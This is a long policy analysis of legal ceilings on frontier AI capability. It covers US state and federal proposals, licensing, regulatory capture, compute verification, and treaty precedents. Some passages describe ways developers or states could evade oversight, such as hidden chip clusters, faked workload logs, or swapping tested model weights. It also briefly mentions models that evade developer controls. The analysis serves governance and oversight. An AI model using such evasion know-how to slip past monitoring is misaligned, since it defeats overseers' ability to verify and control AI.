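The states have moved faster than Congress, but their laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes a little further. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

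None of these laws sets a level of capability that a model may not exceed. A developer could publish its framework, report its incidents, pass its audit and still train a model that can design new biological weapons. The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law covers. That may be enough to make a company file a report on time, but a company that expected to earn billions from a forbidden model could pay the fine and train the model anyway.

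Developers also face ordinary liability lawsuits. Amodei wants to preserve these even for companies that comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability alone cannot keep AI safe. A court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

A state could add a ceiling to its existing law. California would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, but Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

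### Power to block a model

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on self-improving AI, for which Amodei suggests a waiting period. The other four would give a regulator most of what it needs to enforce a ceiling.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh reports that in September Amodei was also considering a limit on computing power for capabilities research. Amodei now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that are not safe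 and secure enough for their capabilities, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release. The first two powers matter most for a ceiling on AI research, because a regulator with power only over releases could not stop a company from using an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, to build a much more capable successor.

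Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It is unclear whether this would cover Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged the model's risks at launch but considered its safeguards adequate, and an agency could have blocked or approved it on the same evidence, depending on how cautious the agency was. To turn this power into an inability ceiling, Congress would have to add a more specific rule, for example that a risk is unacceptable unless the developer can show that its model cannot replace world-leading biological weapons specialists.

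The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier is much more specific and much weaker. Politico published it on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

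| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A federal judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What they could block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department | Work for the government or hold a license from it |
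| State laws | Overrides some | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The word "imminent" would probably exclude every model now in use. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people within a year. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the bill's figure of 50. But the government would have to go to court, where a judge might well find that a 2% chance within a year was not an imminent danger. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, would probably stay on the market for the same reason, unless the government had evidence of a particular attack.

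Under an inability ceiling, a developer has to stop once it can no longer rule out the danger, but the government could use the power in the draft bill only after proving that the danger was real and close. Nearly every frontier model released since May 2025 seems to fall between those two thresholds.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The government already has some power to do this, since an export-control directive in June made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic told critics the draft's wording on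 state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November principles are stricter on every point in the table, but they are still only an outline, while the draft bill was ready for legislators to use.

### Licenses and the burden of proof

Parekh thinks that Amodei's principles on testing and pacing, taken together, come close to a license to train. But a developer that needs a license cannot start training until the regulator agrees. If the regulator only has the power to block training, the developer can go ahead until someone stops it.

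Who has to produce the evidence matters most when the evidence is unclear. METR's tests of Mythos 5 did not establish an upper limit on its ability, but METR thought the model probably could not automate frontier research. If Anthropic had needed a license based on proof of inability, a strict regulator would have refused to let it use the model for research. A regulator that had to show an unacceptable risk would have had little evidence, since METR's best guess was reassuring. A license therefore suits an inability ceiling better, because it requires the developer to produce the evidence.

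A regulator could not test a model before it was trained, so it would have to issue the license in stages. The developer might get permission to train up to a set amount of compute, then need approval to continue training, to use the model internally and to release it. If the developer broke the conditions, the regulator could refuse the next stage, which would be a much bigger threat than a $1 million fine.

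An understaffed licensing regulator could also hold up harmless models for months. The workload should be manageable at first, since by Epoch AI's count only about one model a month passed ControlAI's licensing threshold between GPT-4 and mid-2025. As training gets cheaper, many more developers will reach any fixed threshold. The regulator would then have to choose between reviewing hundreds of applications and raising the threshold, which could let dangerous models through.

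### Regulatory capture

Any of these powers could end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026) made a more detailed case against Amodei's September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that every part of it would benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would require all companies to carry out the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic already does.

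Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An embedded evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply to Anthropic, and would have a reason not to offend it in the meantime. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch, but Karpf points out that the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

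The November plan would partly address this by making evaluators mandatory and giving the government power to act on their findings. But pay would remain a problem. Under Anthropic's draft bill, companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from every developer, choosing the evaluators itself and rotating them between companies. It could also bar evaluators from working for a company for a few years after evaluating it.

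METR's record is mixed evidence on how independent an invited evaluator can be. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review, but it let METR publish sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators can evidently criticize a company that invites them in, but they could not have stopped Anthropic from using its models.

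It would also be odd for a leading company to seek a ceiling purely for commercial advantage, since it would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while its competitors caught up. A company might still lobby for a ceiling just above its own best model. Regulators can guard against this by basing the ceiling on the dangerous capability, regardless of which company is closest to it. A company might also lobby for paperwork that only a large company could afford, which regulators can guard against by exempting developers whose models are far below the ceiling.

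### A statutory ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with any listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would make the basic decision itself, so a company could not avoid the ban by persuading a regulator that its model was safe.

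No current model is superintelligent, so the bill's immediate effect depends on the precursor traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach ordinary systems. This can easily happen. For example, the ban on AI that improves other AI in ControlAI's brief would cover Claude as Anthropic already uses it. But the brief's ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks might not cover any current model, since all six that Epoch AI tested fell short of its standard for employees.

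A law may cover existing models on purpose. MIRI's drafters, for example, set their limit well below the frontier. The objection to covering existing models is strongest when legislators mean to ban future systems and accidentally ban software that millions of people already use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, raised a similar concern in 2023, warning that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would distract from the most powerful systems. But a ban that started only at superintelligence would come far too late to preserve an inability argument, because models that could automate AI research or help create new biological weapons would still be legal.

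Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, an easier target for regulation than superintelligence or compute thresholds. Such a ban would not require people to approve every task, as long as they had enough opportunities to oversee the process as a whole. It would probably not affect any current model. On Anthropic's scale of how much of its research is automated, no tasks are yet at the highest level. Narayanan thinks even that level refers to single tasks, not to an AI that builds its successor.

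Passing any of these laws will be difficult while Trump is president. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Supporters would need two thirds of each house to override a veto.

If Congress did ban closed-loop self-improvement, a company could try to avoid the ban by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed. Congress could instead ban the practice in general terms and let a regulator define how much human involvement is enough and update the definition as research methods change. That would bring back some of the risk of regulatory capture, but a fixed definition in a statute would be easy to evade and slow to amend.

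## Verifying compliance at home and abroad

A capability ceiling is only useful if someone would notice a developer crossing it. An inspector would first find the chips, then check what they are running, how much compute each training run used, and whether the finished model is the one the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. Both matter because a developer could keep perfect records of a permitted run while training a forbidden model at a secret site.

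A government checking its own companies can demand records, search buildings and question staff. Checking another country is harder because its government may be helping to hide AI chips.

### Finding the chips

Countries do not currently have to declare their AI chips to each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would give each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

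New chips are the easier part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center because so few companies are involved. For example, only three make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

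Satellites can find the largest sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. One automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

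These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might generate the power secretly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding chips under the sea, though it is unclear whether anyone could build such sites large enough for frontier training.

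### Why registration thresholds are so small

In practice, a chip like the H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, roughly 40% of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. The time a hidden cluster needs is therefore

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

At this rate, 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, and 16 chips would take about five years.

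| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Almost no outward sign |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | Fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Resembles ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years | Mostly detectable unless deliberately hidden |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Hard to hide |

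About 80 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, so a registration threshold of 100 chips would already be too high for that limit. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16. At the same rate, 16 chips would take five years, but the draft estimates two because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and slightly better use of the chips. It says the threshold might eventually have to fall to eight.

A developer might also try to combine small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if they could train one model together efficiently over the internet. The draft therefore bans networking unregistered clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would still have to find the network.

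A higher cap is much easier to verify because a developer needs more chips to reach it. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 79,000 chips. Aguirre would require a license for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take 79 years to reach the cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about four years the same cluster would need only a year to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today. Regulators who want a wide safety margin need a lower cap, which makes hidden chips harder to find.

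### Checking what the chips are running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference). Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between them. This limit becomes less effective as researchers learn to train models over slow networks.

On-chip mechanisms use features built into the chips. For example, a chip could run only approved software and keep a log that inspectors could analyze without seeing the company's secrets. Some of these security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them without substantial further research. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that versions able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be available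 in months. The draft also estimates that adding mechanisms to existing chips might take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

Inspectors could also attach their own network taps to record the data passing between chips, and power meters to measure how hard the chips are working. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can detect training hidden in a declared inference workload. Over a long run, its test catches most such cases within a day. The result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, so other methods of training might be harder to detect.

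These verification methods do not yet form a finished system. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* offers a first high-level design so that reviewers can look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Until better tools exist, inspectors can fall back on switching the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable even when monitoring is not, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place.

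### Checking the compute and the model

Inspectors can check how much compute a run used by comparing the total work a data center declares with what its chips could have done, estimated from their power use. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ useful FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 10%, the developer could hide 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit every month. The same error would matter much less under a cap of 10²⁷.

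Inspectors can also rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the entries in a log are false and inspectors rerun 300 of them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling cannot reveal work that the developer left out of the log, so inspectors also need the power-based estimate. They also need to rerun the work on a computing cluster that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to be done.

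The finished model requires a similar check. The developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would then repeat a short stretch of training from one copy and see whether it produces the next. A dishonest developer might design data or code to defeat this test, and researchers still need ways to detect that.

Checking that a model matches its declaration is most important when the ceiling is based on capability tests, because a company could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one for its own research. Inspectors could detect the switch by comparing hashes of the tested weights and the weights in use, but only if they could see every model in use. Baker and colleagues also point out that someone still has to show that the technical rule prevents the harm. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below the limit on a biology test, but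 that doesn't prove the test was hard enough.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Monitoring power use would not detect some violations, such as using a new model for research during its waiting period or counting capabilities research as product work. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could read internal records, question researchers and see which models they use. They would judge whether a company's risk controls are adequate and work as described. Lifland supports making such evaluators mandatory. METR has done temporary reviews at Anthropic's invitation, but US law does not yet require companies to admit permanent evaluators.

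Evaluators can miss a project that managers hide from them, so a regulator also needs employees to report such projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 87% if 200 people know about the project, but 18% if 20 people do. Companies that replace human researchers with AI agents could therefore keep secrets more easily.

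Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple enough to start now, although their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Interviews are also fairly simple, but their success depends on how well interviewees can lie undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join one. According to the paper, secret AI research will probably be harder to find than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips and little physical space otherwise.

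| Method | What exists in 2026 | What is still only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Sales records and Epoch AI's public tracing | A registry that countries share and inspect |
| Data-center inspection | Satellite images and ordinary domestic searches | Routine access for foreign inspectors |
| On-chip mechanisms | Basic security features | Versions that withstand a determined state |
| Power meters and network taps | Research on detecting hidden training | Devices that rival states trust |
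| Sampling of workloads | Methods for rerunning declared work | Trusted computers and reliable tests for faked records |
| Embedded evaluators | Reviews by invitation | Permanent access required by law |
| Whistleblowers | Programs that could start now | International channels for reporting secret projects |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A cheater would then have to defeat all six. But they designed this system for projects using thousands of chips over several months, so it offers less protection against the small clusters that could exceed a very low capability cap.

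### A ceiling that binds only one country

If the United States capped only its own developers, Chinese companies could continue past the ceiling. MIRI's drafters estimated in 2025 that a US pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a US–China agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the frontier.

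The United States already tries to preserve its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, but many get through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. In one place, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 44 days, though the smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

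Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. Inspectors with a registry and access to data centers should do better, but the wide range suggests that they would struggle to know how many chips they had missed.

The smuggling estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since November 19 required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

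Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Just Security reports that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A US ceiling would leave them without stronger American models to copy, so they might reach the ceiling quickly and then slow down. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes distillation as one of several ways China tries to make up for its shortage of computing power, along with smuggling, remote access, domestic chips and industrial espionage. The more Chinese developers depend on distillation, the less of its lead the United States would lose by stopping at the ceiling.

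### What happens to countries that refuse

The MIRI draft would make joining attractive by letting members buy chips and run AI under supervision. Countries that refused would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If necessary, members could also cut these countries off from rented chips and AI models. Members would next turn to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a project moving toward superintelligence. The draft leaves open what these further measures would be, so it could lead to sabotage or military conflict.

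Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a different agreement, part of a scenario running to 2040 that AI Futures Project published in July. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. AI Futures Project thinks China might agree because it shares some American fears about AI and would prefer an enforced tie to losing.

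Plan A includes a capability ceiling, but the two countries would raise it together. By the mid-2030s, the ceiling would allow AI about as capable as the greatest human experts. An inability argument would no longer work for such systems, so developers would rely on control, keeping the systems in secure data centers while working on alignment.

The plan assumes China hides 1.5% of its computing power. If China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the hidden share would be the equivalent of 30,000 H100s. These could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about two and a half years. But AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It could take far less time if better algorithms leaked to the project, or if its AI became good enough to find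 them itself.

Countries outside the agreement play a small part in Plan A, because its planners think none of them could do much with AI alone. The United States and China would offer them data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates in return for following the rules. This seems optimistic over decades, since better algorithms would let countries with fewer chips build dangerous models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that agreements of this kind become impossible to verify once academic-grade hardware is enough to build such models.

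Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that both countries would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Friedman adds that verification can show whether a country broke the rules but cannot give it a reason to keep following them as its leaders and relative power change. Negotiators would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks describes this as a political judgment in past talks on banning nuclear tests.

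### Giving up the lead or making a deal possible

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. On this view, a domestic ceiling would be dangerous because China would gain on the United States every month the ceiling lasted. The United States might also lose bargaining power, since China would have less reason to accept an enforced tie if it expected to take the lead anyway. Amodei likewise considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

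Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the small US lead. Making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time however carefully the United States manages it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate Plan A or the MIRI draft. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

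Lifland's approach is reasonable if the pause has a limit. A US ceiling that lasted a few months would use up only part of the US lead and would test whether China was willing to negotiate. A ceiling that lasted years without an agreement would probably do what Anthropic fears, unless China turned out to depend very heavily on American models.

The main difficulty is that Plan A's monitoring technology needs one to two years of work, and the US lead, if it is still about six months, would run out first. Governments would have to start that work before imposing a ceiling, or rely at first on human inspectors and on switching chips off. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. That would preserve the option of a deal without requiring either country to slow down first.

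## Earlier legal limits on the performance of dangerous technologies

Governments have put numerical limits on dangerous technologies before. The limits on warships, underground nuclear tests, uranium enrichment, exported computers and exported encryption are useful comparisons for an AI ceiling. Their negotiators and regulators also faced cheating, disputed measurements and technical progress that made limits outdated.

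### Warships

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a race to build ever larger battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty, reproduced in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited each new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and its guns to a caliber of 16 inches. It also capped total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 each for the American and British navies, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start building capital ships for ten years. Britain kept the *Hood*, although at 41,200 tons it was over the limit.

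The treaty had no inspectors. Each country told the others a new ship's displacement (its weight) and main dimensions when it laid the keel and again when it finished the ship. The treaty's definition of displacement included crew, ammunition and stores but excluded fuel.

The main gap in the limits was smaller warships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the argument over them grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on limiting their number or total tonnage. They agreed only to cap each ship at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, a limit based on Britain's Hawkins class. Navies soon treated this maximum as the standard design for a cruiser. Weapons and Warfare explains that this hurt Britain, which wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and could not afford that many large ones. Britain tried to lower the limit in 1927 and again in 1930. The London treaty of 1930 (text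 held by the National Library of New Zealand) extended limits to American, British and Japanese cruisers and destroyers.

Some countries also lied about the size of their ships. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. The British discovered this in 1936, when the Zara-class *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs, but they chose not to pursue the matter. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, far below their real weight. It gave them 6.1-inch guns to stay within the 1930 limits, then replaced these with 8-inch guns after leaving the treaties. Germany, which had promised Britain to follow similar limits, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000.

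The Washington treaty ended for political reasons. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that the head of Japan's delegation had accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too. Later Japanese leaders wanted equality, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The National Library of New Zealand's text of the 1936 London treaty shows that the other powers tried to lower the gun limit to 14 inches, with an exception if a Washington signatory stayed out. Japan stayed out, so the limit returned to 16 inches, and Japan soon began building the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced over 60,000 tons.

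A cap on pretraining would probably push developers toward post-training, much as the cap on battleships pushed navies toward cruisers. A ceiling at the level of today's best model might also become a target for every developer below it. But battleships took years to build, in shipyards foreigners could often watch, and Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals time to respond. An AI developer could go well past a ceiling within months, and outsiders might not notice.

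### Underground nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, recalls that the two delegations drafted the text with a blank for the yield limit, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were to agree on at their summit. Both governments wanted a treaty partly to strengthen the détente between them.

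The limit did restrict both countries' testing. A 1976 paper in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* notes that both had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade. But the limit did not take effect until March 31, 1976, and the United States tested several larger weapons in the last few months before then. Both countries could also keep the large weapons they had already tested.

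Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. An explosion's magnitude rises with the logarithm of its yield, roughly as

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

where a depends on the rock. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion of the same size looked bigger from a distance. Suppose analysts used a value of a from Nevada that was 0.3 too low for Kazakhstan. They would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or 2.5, and would read a legal 150-kiloton test as about 380 kilotons.

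In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that errors of this kind explained the high readings. The two countries could have settled the question by exchanging geological data and the true yields of some past tests, but they had promised to do so only once they ratified the treaty. The United States did not want to ratify a treaty it thought it could not verify.

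The United States and the Soviet Union followed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests before ratifying the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit while ratification was pending. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, using a hydrodynamic method that estimates the yield from how fast the shock wave spreads through the nearby rock. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with new rules for seismic monitoring, hydrodynamic measurement and, according to the Arms Control Association, on-site inspection. Both countries stopped nuclear test explosions soon afterwards.

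The treaty's history gives reason to hope that a ceiling on AI capability could work even with poor measurements. Two rivals kept to a limit for 14 years before they agreed on how to check it. They also accepted that yields are hard to predict, and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The dispute over Nevada and Kazakhstan resembles the one over OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokenizers, and rival developers could similarly calibrate their tests by measuring the same models together. However, a large training run produces no seismic waves that a rival could detect from another continent. Each government also already had powerful weapons it knew would work, so it gave up less by accepting the limit than a company that depends on better models would give up under an AI ceiling.

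### Uranium enrichment in Iran

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Centrifuges can raise this share, which is about 90% in weapons-grade uranium. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power-plant fuel.

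That looks like a very wide margin, but most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes early. It takes about 250 kilograms of natural uranium to make 30 kilograms at 3.67%, and those 30 kilograms make only one at 90%. The standard formula for separation work, assuming waste with 0.3% uranium-235, gives these results:

| Enrichment | Share of the work to reach 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% |
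| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

The enrichment limit therefore needed other limits around it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) lists them. Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 for 15 years. For ten years it would keep only 6,104 installed centrifuges, all of the oldest type, and use 5,060 of them for enrichment. The 300 kilograms, as uranium hexafluoride, could yield at most about seven kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, well short of the amount needed for a bomb. Negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough for one weapon, a period called the breakout time.

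Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could measure enrichment directly from samples and had continuous access to the main enrichment sites. The Luxembourg Forum notes that inspectors would also monitor the production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and uranium ore processing for 25 years. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed secret supplies of centrifuge parts and uranium. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

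The agreement's critics were more worried about what would happen after the first limits ended, when the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* provided for a "gradual evolution" of Iran's program. The Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that Iran could start building and storing advanced centrifuges in year eight, which would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial period ended.

The agreement collapsed long before then. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded both the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, while cutting back inspectors' access. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of 60% uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that June, and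 the United Nations restored its sanctions in September.

Inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked as long as both sides wanted the agreement, but they could not keep the United States in it or erase Iran's knowledge of how to build better centrifuges. An AI ceiling could fail in the same way, especially if developers kept finding better algorithms while it was in force. The centrifuge limits are still a useful model because they limited how quickly Iran could reach the dangerous level, much as a cap on research compute would for AI developers. Uranium is easier to control than AI, though, because inspectors can weigh it and seal it in a container, whereas someone can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the original in place.

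### Exported computers

US officials wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programs, so they required a license to export any machine above a certain speed. From the early 1990s they measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits up to 2002, and later limits appear in government notices.

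| Year announced | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8.0 |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

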